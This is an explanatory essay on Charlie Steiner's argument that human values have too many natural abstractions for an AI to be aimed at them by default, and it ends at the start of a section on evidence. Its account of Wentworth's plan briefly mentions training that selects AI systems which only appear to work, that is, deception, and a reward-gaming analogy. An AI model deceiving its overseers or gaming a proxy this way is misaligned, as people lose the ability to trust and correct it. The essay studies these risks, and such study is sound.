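# Charlie Steiner's argument that there are too many natural abstractions of human values

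## Natural abstractions and the plan to aim an AI at human values

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue. One hope in the field is that a capable AI, merely by learning to predict the world, will form many of the same concepts that people use, including "human values". Its makers could then find that concept inside the AI and make it the AI's goal, instead of writing down everything people care about. In December 2022 Charlie Steiner, who writes about alignment, described a difficulty with this plan. People have many concepts they call "human values", and if any of them is the kind that an AI would form unprompted, it is just as plausible that nearly all of them are. The makers would still have to pick the right one from many similar concepts.

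Steiner made the argument in "Take 4: One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them", a post of a few hundred words published on 5 December 2022 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two connected forums that carry much of the informal research on alignment. It was the fourth entry in Steiner's *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, a writing exercise planned as one new opinion a day for 25 days, which ended on Christmas Day with its 14th entry. Steiner accepted that the structure of the world would supply most of what an AI needs to pick out human values, but denied that it would supply almost all of it. The idea that the world's structure could help in this way comes largely from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has spent several years on a theory of abstraction.

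### What makes an abstraction natural

An abstraction is a summary of part of the world that keeps what is useful for prediction or communication and drops the rest. Wentworth gave "useful" a more exact sense in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020): a good summary keeps whatever is relevant to things far away. An astronomer who predicts the path of the sun can treat every other star as a point, because at such distances only a star's total mass and the location of its centre of mass make a difference. In symbols, let X be the full state of some small region and f(X) a summary of it. The summary is adequate if, for anything Y that is far away from X,

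P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

Someone who knows only the summary can predict distant things as well as someone who knows every detail. The distance may be in space, in time, or along a chain of causes.

The main example in Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) is a tree. The exact position of each molecule in a tree affects its surroundings, but the random motion of the air between the tree and an observer hides the effect unless the observer also knows the state of all that air. Most of the information in the tree is therefore irrelevant at a distance, although the causal connection never breaks. The concept "tree" covers the small part that remains relevant, including what an observer can learn from one tree about other trees.

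An abstraction is natural if it is so useful and easy to learn that most capable learners of the same world will form it. "Tree" qualifies, on Wentworth's account, because the summary stays much the same whichever notion of "far away" one chooses. A reviewer of the essay gave "head or thumb but not any other body part" as an example of a less natural concept. People can form this concept, but it would rarely occur to them when interpreting what they see. The reviewer concluded that naturalness is a matter of degree, and added that it depends partly on the learner. Brains and image-recognition networks both tend to look for recurring patterns that occupy one place, which may explain some of their agreement.

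The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises from such cases. It is the claim that different minds, human and artificial, converge on roughly the same abstractions, and that most human concepts are among them. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divided it into three parts:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system itself can hold all the information that matters far away.
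- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of learners arrive at approximately the same summaries.

He regarded the first two as empirical claims and the third as more mathematical, something that theorems should eventually settle.

Some of the evidence for natural abstractions comes from how children learn words. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, Wentworth estimated that a learner who considered every possible way of sorting images into "apple" and "not apple" would need about two to the power of a million examples to find the right one, whereas babies need one or two. Babies must therefore start with a short list of candidate concepts, and since the adults around them mean the same thing by "apple", their lists must largely agree. This is evidence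 that humans converge on the same concepts, but it is weaker evidence about minds built differently. For those, Wentworth relied on neural networks, in which researchers had repeatedly found concepts such as "tree" in an easily readable form.

Convergence also doesn't settle how many good concepts there are for a given subject. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that learners form abstractions that work, from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", that each phenomenon has only one natural abstraction. Alignment becomes much easier if the second is true. The commenter believed only the first, and took rival scientific schools as evidence against the second.

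### How alignment might happen by default

*Alignment By Default* applied the hypothesis to human values. Wentworth asked what would happen if AI developers carried on as they were in 2020, adding data and computing power to deep learning and keeping whatever seemed to work. He thought it plausible, though unlikely, that this would produce an aligned AI.

The argument begins with a distinction between containing information and being able to find it. Suppose a computer simulates every molecule in a group of people. The simulation can predict anything those people will do, including what they do because of their values, so in one sense it contains their values. But nothing in the simulation marks which features of the molecules make up those values. Wentworth calls this missing information the embedding, meaning the way a concept is represented inside a model. He uses "pointing" to human values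 to mean specifying their embedding so that the concept can serve as the AI's goal. He thinks pointing is the hard part, since any model that predicts people well enough will contain their values somewhere.

A molecular simulation of a forest likewise contains every tree without identifying any of them. Yet in many neural networks that learn only to predict, the embedding of "tree" is simple: one neuron, one channel, or one direction in the activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes an input) of a few neurons. Wentworth argues that a molecular simulation can do without abstractions because it passes enormous amounts of information from each step to the next. A real network has far less capacity, so to predict distant things it has to work with compact summaries, and natural abstractions are the summaries that suffice.

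Wentworth then extended the reasoning from trees to values. He acknowledged that a tree is an object, while values are a property of certain objects, namely humans. He proposed that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. The concept "human" summarises a lot of information, which divides approximately into components, one of which is what humans value. On this basis he gave about a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values. Much of his doubt concerned the properties of natural abstractions, and some came from the possibility that natural abstraction was the wrong way to think about the matter.

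*BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) has since provided more direct evidence on this step. The researchers looked for ten values, including equality, curiosity, courage and patriotism, inside six open language models. For each value, they trained a linear probe on only abstract descriptions of that value. A linear probe is a simple formula that reads a score off one direction in the model's activations. The probes then picked out the same value in stories about concrete events and in written reasoning about decisions. When the researchers pushed a model's activations along one of these directions, its judgments about events and its choices between actions shifted accordingly. This is good evidence that individual values can have simple embeddings. It is weaker evidence for Wentworth's estimate, which concerned human values as a whole. The relevance scores used to train the probes also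 came from another language model, GPT-4o. And because language models learn from human writing, they might acquire these concepts from how people use the words, whether or not the concepts are natural in Wentworth's sense.

One way to use a simple embedding, if one exists, is to search the network's internals for the part that represents human values and build on that. Wentworth considered this possible but thought researchers might not recognise the embedding even when looking at it, because nobody knows what sort of mathematical object human values are.

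The other way is to let further training find it. But any data about what people want is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real thing. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) gives an example in which an AI shows people pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In some of those worlds a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news, and the viewers do not notice it, but they give low rankings to the few worlds in which mass graves appear in news broadcasts. From these answers the AI may learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported, which fits the rankings but not what the viewers care about.

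*Alignment By Default* suggests that bad data might help. If human feedback is noisy enough, the explanation that it reflects human values will fit it about as well as the explanation that it reflects the particular process the developers used to collect it. Nothing steers a system that starts from scratch towards the first explanation, but a system that starts from a predictive model with a simple embedding of human values already contains that explanation and can score well by using it. As Wentworth put it, the system would be using a model of human values "as a proxy for our proxy".

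A second reviewer restated this step in terms of learning theory. An AI may receive a long stream of observations but only occasional labels. If the rule behind the labels is complicated, the AI needs a great many of them to learn it from scratch, but a few may be enough if the rule is short when stated in terms of features the AI has already formed from its observations. The first reviewer gave the example of a traveller who shares no language with a companion. If the companion points at two power outlets in succession, the traveller will conclude that they mean power outlets, not places to avoid touching with a screwdriver. The second reviewer stressed that natural abstractions could reduce the number of examples an AI needs, but not to zero, and that someone still has to decide how the examples relate to human values.

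Assuming that the simple embedding exists, Wentworth gave the training step a 10 to 20 percent chance of working. The feedback has to be good enough to single out human values from the other concepts in the model, but not so good that the system works out how the feedback is collected and models that process instead. He noted that it may be impossible to meet both conditions, and that most training objectives would probably fail to do so. Developers might still find a workable objective by trial and error, keeping the systems that seem to do what people want. But this also selects for systems that only appear to work, and Wentworth expected such deception to be the main way the approach would fail.

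Multiplying the two estimates gives between 7 and 14 percent, which agrees with his figure of about 10 percent for the whole path in the short term. For the long term he suggested perhaps half that, because the first aligned AI would then have to align its successors, and nobody would be able to tell for certain whether it was aligned itself. The path interested him despite these odds because, if it worked, the AI would be pursuing a basically correct model of human values, and each generation of AI would have less error to pass on to the next.

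These figures date from 2020, before developers trained chatbots on human feedback at scale, and are now of interest mainly for the structure of the argument. Others have since made a similar case based on later systems. For example, a more recent essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, observes that present AIs have to grasp concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early in development. It concludes that these concepts are therefore more likely to shape AIs' motivations, but grants that an AI can understand a concept without caring about it. Wentworth's work has moved towards the first of the two routes. In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) describes his aim as understanding abstraction well enough to search an AI's internal concepts for a good target and then redirect the AI towards it. Much of his effort has gone into natural latents, his formal version of natural abstractions.

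### The doubt about human values

Both routes depend on the AI having a concept of human values that resembles the human one, and readers expected the plan to fail here. The standard objection comes from two older essays that Wentworth assumed his readers knew, "Value is Fragile" and "Thou Art Godshatter". According to this objection, human values are a jumble of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, and a mind with a different history has no reason to arrive at a concept that fits them. Wentworth replied that trees are also products of evolution and just as untidy inside, yet "tree" is a natural abstraction. His example shows that something with a messy origin can still have a natural concept, but not that human values do. Wentworth later explained that he was much surer that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that values themselves are.

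The first reviewer doubted that "human values" names a suitable target for an AI. If it means what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection, people could look at ten examples without recognising what they have in common. If it means whatever people have in mind when they use the words, an AI can learn it from ordinary text whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, but it is so full of contradictions that nobody should want an AI to maximise it.

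A commenter on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) raised a further objection. The post describes how Wentworth's views differ from those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about alignment who expects AIs to think in concepts alien to ours. The commenter was willing to believe that an AI would have a recognisable concept of electrons, because electrons are part of every learner's environment, but argued that the boundaries of some other concepts depend on the mind that holds them. An AI might have no equivalent of "easy to understand", for example, because what is easy depends on who is doing the understanding. The commenter thought the same was true of human values. Another participant replied that predicting people requires predicting what they will pursue, so an efficient model of the human world should represent human values fairly explicitly, whatever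 kind of mind contains it.

That exchange did not settle the question. Wentworth put a probability of perhaps 10 to 20 percent on Yudkowsky being basically right about alien concepts, and wrote that in such a world a 99 percent chance of catastrophe would seem reasonable to him. All of these worries are that there may be no natural abstraction of human values for people and AIs to share. Steiner mentions this problem first, as the one readers would expect, and then asks what happens to the plan if there are many such abstractions.

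## Steiner's argument that human values have many natural abstractions

Steiner has a PhD in condensed matter physics and works independently on value learning, the problem of getting an AI to learn what people want. "Take 4" is very compressed, and the argument is easier to examine as a numbered list:

1. People describe one another in several ontologies. An ontology is the set of basic concepts in which a mind or a theory describes the world. More than one of these ontologies contains an abstraction that people call "human values".
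2. If none of these abstractions is natural, the plan fails for the familiar reason that people and AIs share no concept of human values. If any of them is natural, it is just as plausible that nearly all of them are.
3. The abstractions may not be separate items. They may shade into one another along a continuum.
4. The structure of the world therefore narrows the choice of concept without completing it. The developers' examples, and their standards for telling good results from bad ones, have to do the rest.

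### One person, several sets of values

For example, suppose a woman buys the cheapest chicken every week but tells her friends that nobody should make animals suffer to save money. After thinking it over, she concludes that she ought to eat less meat, but that feeding her family on a tight budget comes first. A supermarket analyst would say that she values low prices and is indifferent to animal welfare. Her stated principles would better predict her vote on a ban on cages. Her considered judgement probably best predicts which new habits she would still be glad of in a year. Each of these summaries keeps the information relevant to something distant, so each is a good abstraction by Wentworth's test. But an AI that stocked her kitchen would buy different food depending on which summary it took to be her values.

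*Learning (meta-)preferences* finds the same split in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a scheme in which an AI tries to help a person, assuming that the person knows the true goal and wants to achieve it. Real people do not fit this assumption. The AI could legitimately conclude either that a person's true preferences are the ones their behaviour implies or that they are the ones the person states, and nothing in the design favours either answer.

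Some of the variety comes only from loose wording. *Don't use the phrase "human values"* argues that "human" can mean the speaker, any individual, most people, or people as they would be after reflection, and that the phrase blurs what people prefer with what is morally good. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, also call the phrase a flexible expression that writers often leave to intuition. More careful wording would fix this, but it would not resolve the case of the woman and her chicken, because that case already concerns one person's preferences at one time.

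Steiner is concerned with differences in the models behind people's words. In *Reducing Goodhart*, an earlier sequence of five posts, he compares "I like dancing" with "I like tasting sugar". In the first model, dancing is a part of the day, like taking the bus. The second model is much narrower and covers brief bodily sensations, with alternatives like touching sandpaper. Someone who likes both would not want to give up dancing to stay at home eating sugar, but neither model contains a rule for weighing them against each other.

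Psychology also provides evidence of this variety. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in a standard decision puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change what people report about their own values. All this evidence makes the first premise the best supported of the four.

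### Why Steiner denies that there is one true set

Steiner came to this view by asking how an AI could learn to think about people as people do. *The artificial intentional stance* (2019) borrows a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking the intentional stance towards something means predicting its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, instead of working out what its atoms will do. Steiner argued that developers could not just add this stance to an AI's best scientific model of the world. Understanding that someone wants to eat a strawberry also requires thinking of the strawberry as something a person can get and eat, so each way of ascribing desires brings a whole ontology with it. Steiner also doubted that training an AI to predict efficiently would single out the human way of ascribing desires, because the psychological models people use have changed over history.

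Another of Steiner's 2019 posts examined a plan for giving an AI commands in ordinary language. The AI would learn to represent both English sentences and states of the world in one internal space. Its makers would enter a phrase such as "human values satisfied", and the AI would choose actions that made the world match it. Steiner described the phrase as picking out a direction in this space that the AI would treat as goodness. The hope was that a slightly different direction would not ruin the future. Steiner thought such an AI might handle everyday matters, such as someone's wish to go to the gym, but doubted it would model people the way they want to be modelled.

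*Reducing Goodhart* goes further and denies that people have one set of "True Values" for an AI to find. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that when people optimise a stand-in for what they want, the two diverge. The usual statement of the law assumes that they want a definite thing. But Steiner points out that a person is a physical system, and anyone who infers values from that system has to choose which atoms count as the person, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend a preference to unfamiliar situations. Different choices yield different values. Steiner compares an inferred preference to the ideal gas law, which is useful within its limits but not a fundamental law of physics.

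One commenter on the sequence objected that these difficulties make the best description of a person's values hard to find, but don't show that none exists. Steiner conceded that the claim needed a clearer statement, and explained that its target was the habit of judging an AI by comparing its results with a person's true utility function, a single rule that scores every possible outcome. The last post of the sequence, *Goodhart: Endgame*, answers the objection more directly by arguing that even exact knowledge of someone's brain may leave room for different conclusions about what that person wants. If so, the problem is more than a shortage of evidence. But nobody has such knowledge, and a critic could reasonably expect a complete account of the brain to favour one description.

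Another commenter proposed that preferences vary with circumstances. A person might want apples in one environment and crisps in another, and an AI would only need to check which environment it was in. Steiner replied that people's choices don't fit a consistent scoring rule even within a single environment. The woman with the chicken is an example, since her three sets of values apply to the same kitchen on the same day.

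In a later discussion, a reader argued that the position undermines itself, because if there is no fact about what a person wants overall, there is no fact about whether an AI is aligned with that person, and so no alignment problem. Steiner pointed back to the sequence, which compares reasonable models of the same people with one another rather than with the people's true values. In one of its examples, trainers rewarded dolphins for each piece of rubbish they brought out of a pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it into smaller pieces. Any sensible model of the trainers implies that they wanted a clean pool, so this was clearly a failure. On this account, the word "aligned" becomes vague only where the reasonable models disagree.

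This seems enough to answer the charge that human values are meaningless, though someone still has to decide which models are reasonable. Steiner would leave that to people's own preferences about how others should model them, and admits this is circular but considers the circularity acceptable. The approach also gives an AI a larger target, since according to *Goodhart: Endgame* it need only land somewhere in "the fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us". The danger is that some of the natural candidates lie outside the range people would accept, not that there are many of them. The supermarket's model of the woman is useful and easy to learn, but she might well object if an AI ran her life by it.

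### From one natural abstraction to nearly all of them

"Take 4" gives no further defence of the claim that if any of these abstractions is natural, nearly all of them plausibly are. The claim rests on symmetry, since people learn all these ways of describing one another and use them for similar purposes. Whatever makes one natural would therefore seem to make the others natural too.

*Reducing Goodhart* lends this some support. Steiner calls a preference "competent" there if ascribing it to someone is very useful for predicting what that person does. He also suggests a rough measure for models of people, which is the bits of information gained in prediction minus the bits needed to describe the model. Conflicting preferences can both be competent. For example, someone may want to eat bacon and also want to stay slim, and an observer who knows about both preferences will predict that person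 better than one who knows about only one.

But such a measure also lets some abstractions score higher than others, and *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* similarly replies that naturalness comes in degrees. The best predictor of a person might be a physical description with no preferences in it, which makes it hard to simply trust the preferences in the highest-scoring model, an option Steiner found tempting. The comparison has to be limited to models that treat people as agents, and Steiner did not know how to define that class. The history of psychology also poses a problem for the symmetry claim, because if people have dropped some of their older ways of describing one another, those ways may never have been especially natural.

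The day after "Take 4", Steiner published a companion objection, "Take 5", in which he argued that a neural network that has found one way to solve a problem gains nothing by finding another, so it may never learn some abstractions that would have worked well. An AI might therefore learn only some of the natural abstractions of human values. That would leave fewer candidates to choose from, but the one its makers wanted could be among those missing.

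### A related theorem about behaviour

When readers insist that there must be a fact about what a person wants, Steiner sometimes cites a mathematical result. Suppose a man drives to work every day. One interpretation is that he wants above all to survive, and drives because it is normal in his culture and he has a poor feel for statistics. Another is that he weighs the risk sensibly and has more complicated goals. Both interpretations fit his behaviour, but they differ on what he wants and which of his actions are mistakes.

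Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this. They describe a person's behaviour by a policy π, which specifies an action for every situation. They suppose that it results from a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's reasoning and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if

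p(R) = π.

To give the AI its best chance, they assume it already knows π perfectly. Even then, any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π.

One would hope to rule out such tricks by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and construct three pairs that always fit:

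- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

A short program can produce any of these from π. Every compatible pair contains enough information to generate π, so no pair can be much simpler than these three. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in the correct pair gives another pair that fits equally well and is similarly complex, but in which the person wants the opposite of what they really want. Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that the correct pair is probably more complex than the contrived ones, because it has to record the extent of every human bias. They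 conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, and that it cannot learn these from observation.

The theorem resembles Steiner's argument but supports a different claim, because it counts every way of splitting behaviour into goals and reasoning, however contrived, whereas Steiner counts only natural abstractions. A supporter of Wentworth's plan can answer the theorem by pointing out that the contrived pairs are not abstractions at all. In the second pair, for example, the reward function is only a copy of the policy and summarises nothing. People also don't interpret one another in these ways. *Humans interpreting humans* observes that people largely agree about who is drunk, trusting or irrational, and attributes this to their using similar mental machinery to judge themselves and others. None of this answers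 Steiner, whose candidates are descriptions that people do use. But Steiner has no proof that more than one of these descriptions is natural.

The theorem is also only about behaviour. In the discussion about whether "aligned" has a meaning, the same reader objected that an AI could use other evidence, such as the structure of the brain and the fact that humans evolved. Steiner replied that knowing humans evolved helps only someone who already knows what evolved creatures tend to want, and that this knowledge depends on earlier choices about how to interpret them.

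*Learning human preferences* adds that several internal mechanisms can usually account for the same outward behaviour, and compares them to the two early formulations of quantum mechanics, which looked very different but turned out to be equivalent. The choice between equivalent formulations is harmless in physics because they make the same predictions, but a similar choice between models of a person's values may do a lot of harm. Steiner notes that two such models could predict exactly the same actions and still disagree completely, in some situations, about what the person would prefer.

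### How much work the examples have to do

If several natural concepts remain, the developers have to show the AI which one they mean. They could do this with an extensional definition, which gives examples of what does and does not fall under the concept. According to Steiner, the larger the space of similar concepts, the more care these examples require.

A simple calculation, offered here as an illustration, gives a sense of the scale. Suppose that an AI has one concept its makers intend and N wrong ones, and that each wrong concept disagrees with the intended one on at least a fraction e of cases. The makers label m randomly chosen cases correctly. A wrong concept fits a single label with probability at most 1 − e, and fits all of them with probability at most (1 − e)^m. The chance that any of the N wrong concepts survives is therefore at most

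N(1 − e)^m.

To bring this below 1 percent, the makers need roughly the following numbers of labels:

| Wrong concepts (N) | Minimum disagreement (e) | Labels needed (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 690 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1,150 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 11,500 |

Having a hundred times as many wrong concepts raises the number of labels the makers need by only about two thirds, while making the concepts ten times harder to tell apart raises it tenfold. The similarity of the concepts is therefore a much bigger problem than their number, which is what "too many" in Steiner's title refers to. These totals are still small next to Wentworth's estimate of two to the power of a million examples for a learner with no prior list of concepts, so the structure of the world would remove most of the need for examples.

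A continuum of concepts is harder to deal with. In a comment on *Reducing Goodhart*, Steiner contrasted two pictures of a person. The usual one is a mind with a couple of dozen distinct parts, each with its own aims. The other is something like 10,000 models of the person, most of them overlapping. When concepts shade into one another, some of the wrong ones will differ from the intended one in almost no cases, and no finite set of labels can exclude them all. Labels can only limit the AI to concepts close to the intended one, which is good enough only if small differences stay small.

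The makers could save effort by choosing their cases deliberately. If each question ruled out half of the remaining concepts, ten questions would be enough to find the right one among a thousand. But the informative questions are the ones to which the candidate concepts give different answers, and the people doing the labelling may not have a settled answer to those. The woman might say yes to the AI buying the cheap chicken when she is at the checkout, and no when she is at dinner with friends. If she labels some cases in each frame of mind, her labels may fit none of the candidates. The calculation only works if the labels are correct, and somebody must decide which concept to aim for before anyone can know which labels are correct.

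People can also misjudge the AI behaviour they are evaluating. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) address the problem that human feedback becomes less reliable as AI systems grow more capable. They propose modelling what an evaluator believes about the AI's behaviour to interpret the feedback better. This could correct for labels based on false impressions, but it would not identify which of several sets of values a well-informed evaluator was expressing.

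The most serious limitation of the calculation is that it covers only cases of the kind the makers sampled. A powerful AI may change the world in ways that create situations where concepts that agreed on 99.9 percent of ordinary cases disagree. Steiner gives the example of an AI that searches for the ideal meal using ten models of someone's taste in food. It finds a meal that scores 2 out of 10 on nine of the models and 1,000 out of 10 on the last. If the AI averages the scores, this meal gets about 102, and the AI will choose it over a meal that scores 9 on all ten models. The harder the AI searches, the more likely it is to find such cases.

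Steiner's remedy is to give more weight to the pessimistic models, or to penalise disagreement among the models, so that the AI stays in situations where they broadly agree. A commenter on *Goodhart: Endgame* pointed out that this may not always be possible, because the future will differ from the past whatever an AI does, especially if people want it to invent new technologies, and sometimes every available option will be unfamiliar.

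## Whether one abstraction of human values is the most natural

"Take 4" treats the candidate concepts of human values as about equally natural. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, a short reply whose author expressed little confidence in it, argues that some are more natural than others. On this view, a concept is more natural when efficient learners favour it more strongly and when its embedding in the models they learn is simpler. An AI should then use the most natural concept in any cluster of similar ones, and the others would matter much less.

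The reply also offers a guess at what that concept would be for human values. It defines "ideal values" as those that fully informed people would be happy for a powerful AI to optimise. It says these are probably not the most natural abstraction, and proposes their "minimal latents" instead, roughly the smallest summary of what those values have in common.

### Whether the most natural concept is the one people want

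A commenter objected that this seems to concede Steiner's point, because the AI would learn something other than the values people want it to optimise. One reply was that the most natural concept is a minimal model of what all the models of human values share. Another participant asked what anyone could do with such a model. The eventual answer was that it would be a safe goal for an AI, meaning it would not lead to an existential catastrophe, but nobody gave an argument for this.

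The reply and the discussion describe this shared core differently. If it summarises ideal values, someone has to know which values are ideal before looking for it, which is the choice Steiner says remains. If it summarises every model that people use, an AI could find it without making that choice, but the supermarket's model of its customers would then count as much as the customers' own, and people would have no particular reason to be happy with the result.

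A shared core also can't settle anything on which the models differ. All three models of the woman who buys the cheapest chicken imply that she wants to feed her family and avoid food poisoning, but they differ on which chicken to buy, so the core leaves this open. An AI that maximised only the core could sacrifice anything the core omits, including her budget and the welfare of the animals. An AI that took no action whenever the core gave no answer would be safer. That is close to Steiner's proposal to keep an AI in situations where reasonable models broadly agree, and it makes better sense of the claim about safety.

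A ranking by naturalness could also favour a concept that people would reject. The supermarket's model is short and predicts purchases well, so it could easily rank above the woman's considered judgement.

The ranking of concepts by naturalness matters more when the gap between them is larger. Suppose a learner halves its initial confidence in a concept for every extra bit needed to describe it. A concept ten bits shorter than the intended one then starts with odds of about 1,000 to 1 in its favour. If the learner assigns a 10% chance to any label being wrong, each correct label on a case where the two concepts disagree shifts the odds towards the intended concept by a factor of nine, so four such labels are enough to make it the more likely one. The AI's makers could therefore teach it a less natural concept if they can find cases where the two disagree and know the right answers. Without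 such cases, the AI keeps the more natural concept, whether or not it is the one they want.

### When two natural concepts must be the same

Proving that rival natural concepts are the same concept would answer Steiner better than ranking them. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell proved something of this kind in *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some part of the world but may explain it using different internal variables, or latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew his could work out hers.

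Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of what the agents observe, and let Λ be a latent. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, requires Λ to account for all the dependence between the two parts:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

The second, redundancy, requires that either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0.

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after someone has seen that part.

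For example, suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and X₁ and X₂ are the first and second 500 flips. Many heads in X₁ suggest many heads in X₂. But for someone who knows the bias, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so the bias satisfies mediation. Either set also provides an estimate of the bias. For a roughly fair coin, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 0.02, so redundancy holds approximately. If the parts were three single flips, no flip would reveal much about the bias, and there would be no good natural latent.

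The main theorem is that if one latent, Λ, satisfies mediation and another, Λ′, satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. This is because anyone can work out Λ′ from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it consists of information the two parts share, and Λ accounts for everything they share. If both latents are natural, each determines the other. For example, one person might describe the coin by its chance of heads and another by the odds of heads, but the two descriptions contain the same information.

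The result also holds approximately. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂ bits, then knowing Λ leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell give an example with two batches of 1,000 coin flips, in which Λ′ is whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. They also prove a converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice her guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice's latent has to be recoverable from each.

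If two of Steiner's candidates were natural latents over the same parts of the world, they would be equivalent, and it would not matter which one the makers chose. But the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on how to divide up what they observe. Different divisions can produce different latents, as they might for the woman with the chicken:

| X₁ | X₂ | Natural latent, if one exists |
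|---|---|---|
| Her receipts, January to June | Her receipts, July to December | Her buying habits |
| Her conversations, January to June | Her conversations, July to December | Her stated principles |
| Both, January to June | Both, July to December | Her buying habits and stated principles together |
| All her receipts | All her conversations | Only what the two share, such as the size of her family |

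The latent is unique within each row, but the theorem does not imply that it is the same across rows. The third row comes closest to a single concept of her values, but it contains two conflicting sets of values and no rule for choosing between them. The fourth resembles the shared core in the reply to Steiner and leaves out the conflict.

Wentworth has argued that the local and causal structure of the universe strongly favours some divisions over others. For instance, mixing the states of five distant regions of space into one variable would make little sense. This rules out many contrived divisions, but it doesn't obviously favour receipts over conversations, since both are ordinary parts of the woman's life. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

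Readers of their earlier work on natural latents had raised similar problems. One pointed out that every subset of dogs, such as grey dogs with three legs, may have its own latent, and that no AI could learn them all. Another observed that even if "good" is a natural abstraction, "seems good but is actually bad" is one too, and an AI's makers would have to distinguish between them.

### Whether concepts depend on the learner

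*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when learners share concepts, this is almost entirely because the learners are similar. A system that sees the world through a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", for example. The essay also describes a game on a 6-by-6 grid of black or white pixels. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. Another scores for black pixels in the central square and white ones around the rim. If both must use short programs, the first needs the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and the second needs "middle" and "rim". A player with enough memory could follow a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels and would need none of these concepts.

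A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis replied that learners need similar environments to converge on the same abstractions, but that sufficiently capable ones don't need similar senses or goals. People can't see radio waves, yet "radio wave" became a useful concept as human abilities grew. The defender accepted that the hypothesis would be false if general-purpose, capable agents with different goals failed to converge. The defender also claimed that each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, and that weaker agents use different subsets of it. This conflicts with Steiner's suggestion that concepts of human values may form a continuum. A discrete set would make the makers' task easier, but it might still contain several concepts of human values.

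Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect convergence. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, which connects it with Wentworth's earlier argument that networks of limited capacity need compact summaries. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, which suits a system that can't rely on any single input.

Another commenter proposed putting both players of the pixel game on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other, which would give it a reason to learn the other's concepts. For human values, this is probably the best reply to the essay, because an AI that works among people has to predict them. But it also supports Steiner's argument, because predicting what the woman will do at the checkout takes one model of her and predicting what she will say at dinner takes another, so the AI has a reason to learn both.

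But an AI may not learn both, because a second solution doesn't help a network that already has one that works. In *Take 5*, Steiner calls this gradient starvation and says the concepts a network learns may then depend on its random starting point. Training methods that encourage more exploration can help, but the network may forget an old solution when it finds a better one.

Steiner distinguishes abstractions that most agents would find useful from vital ones, which an agent needs to do certain tasks. A network that does such a task well must have learned the abstractions vital to it. He suspects that concepts like "discrete object" are vital and that "human values" is not. A commenter placed natural abstractions between the two, defining them as those on which systems shaped by local, step-by-step selection converge. By that definition, if networks with different starting points settled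 on different concepts of human values, none of those concepts would be natural. The plan would then fail for the older reason that there is no natural concept of human values.

Steiner lists three possible remedies. Developers could build an AI that searches more widely in a controlled way, aim for one that searches as people do, or use information about people to steer which concepts it learns. The third largely abandons the hope that an AI will learn the right concept from the world without being steered.

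### Evidence from trained networks

To test Steiner's claim directly, researchers would have to search a network for several rival models of the same person's values and compare how easy each one is to extract. No one seems to have done this, but other experiments provide indirect evidence about the claim.

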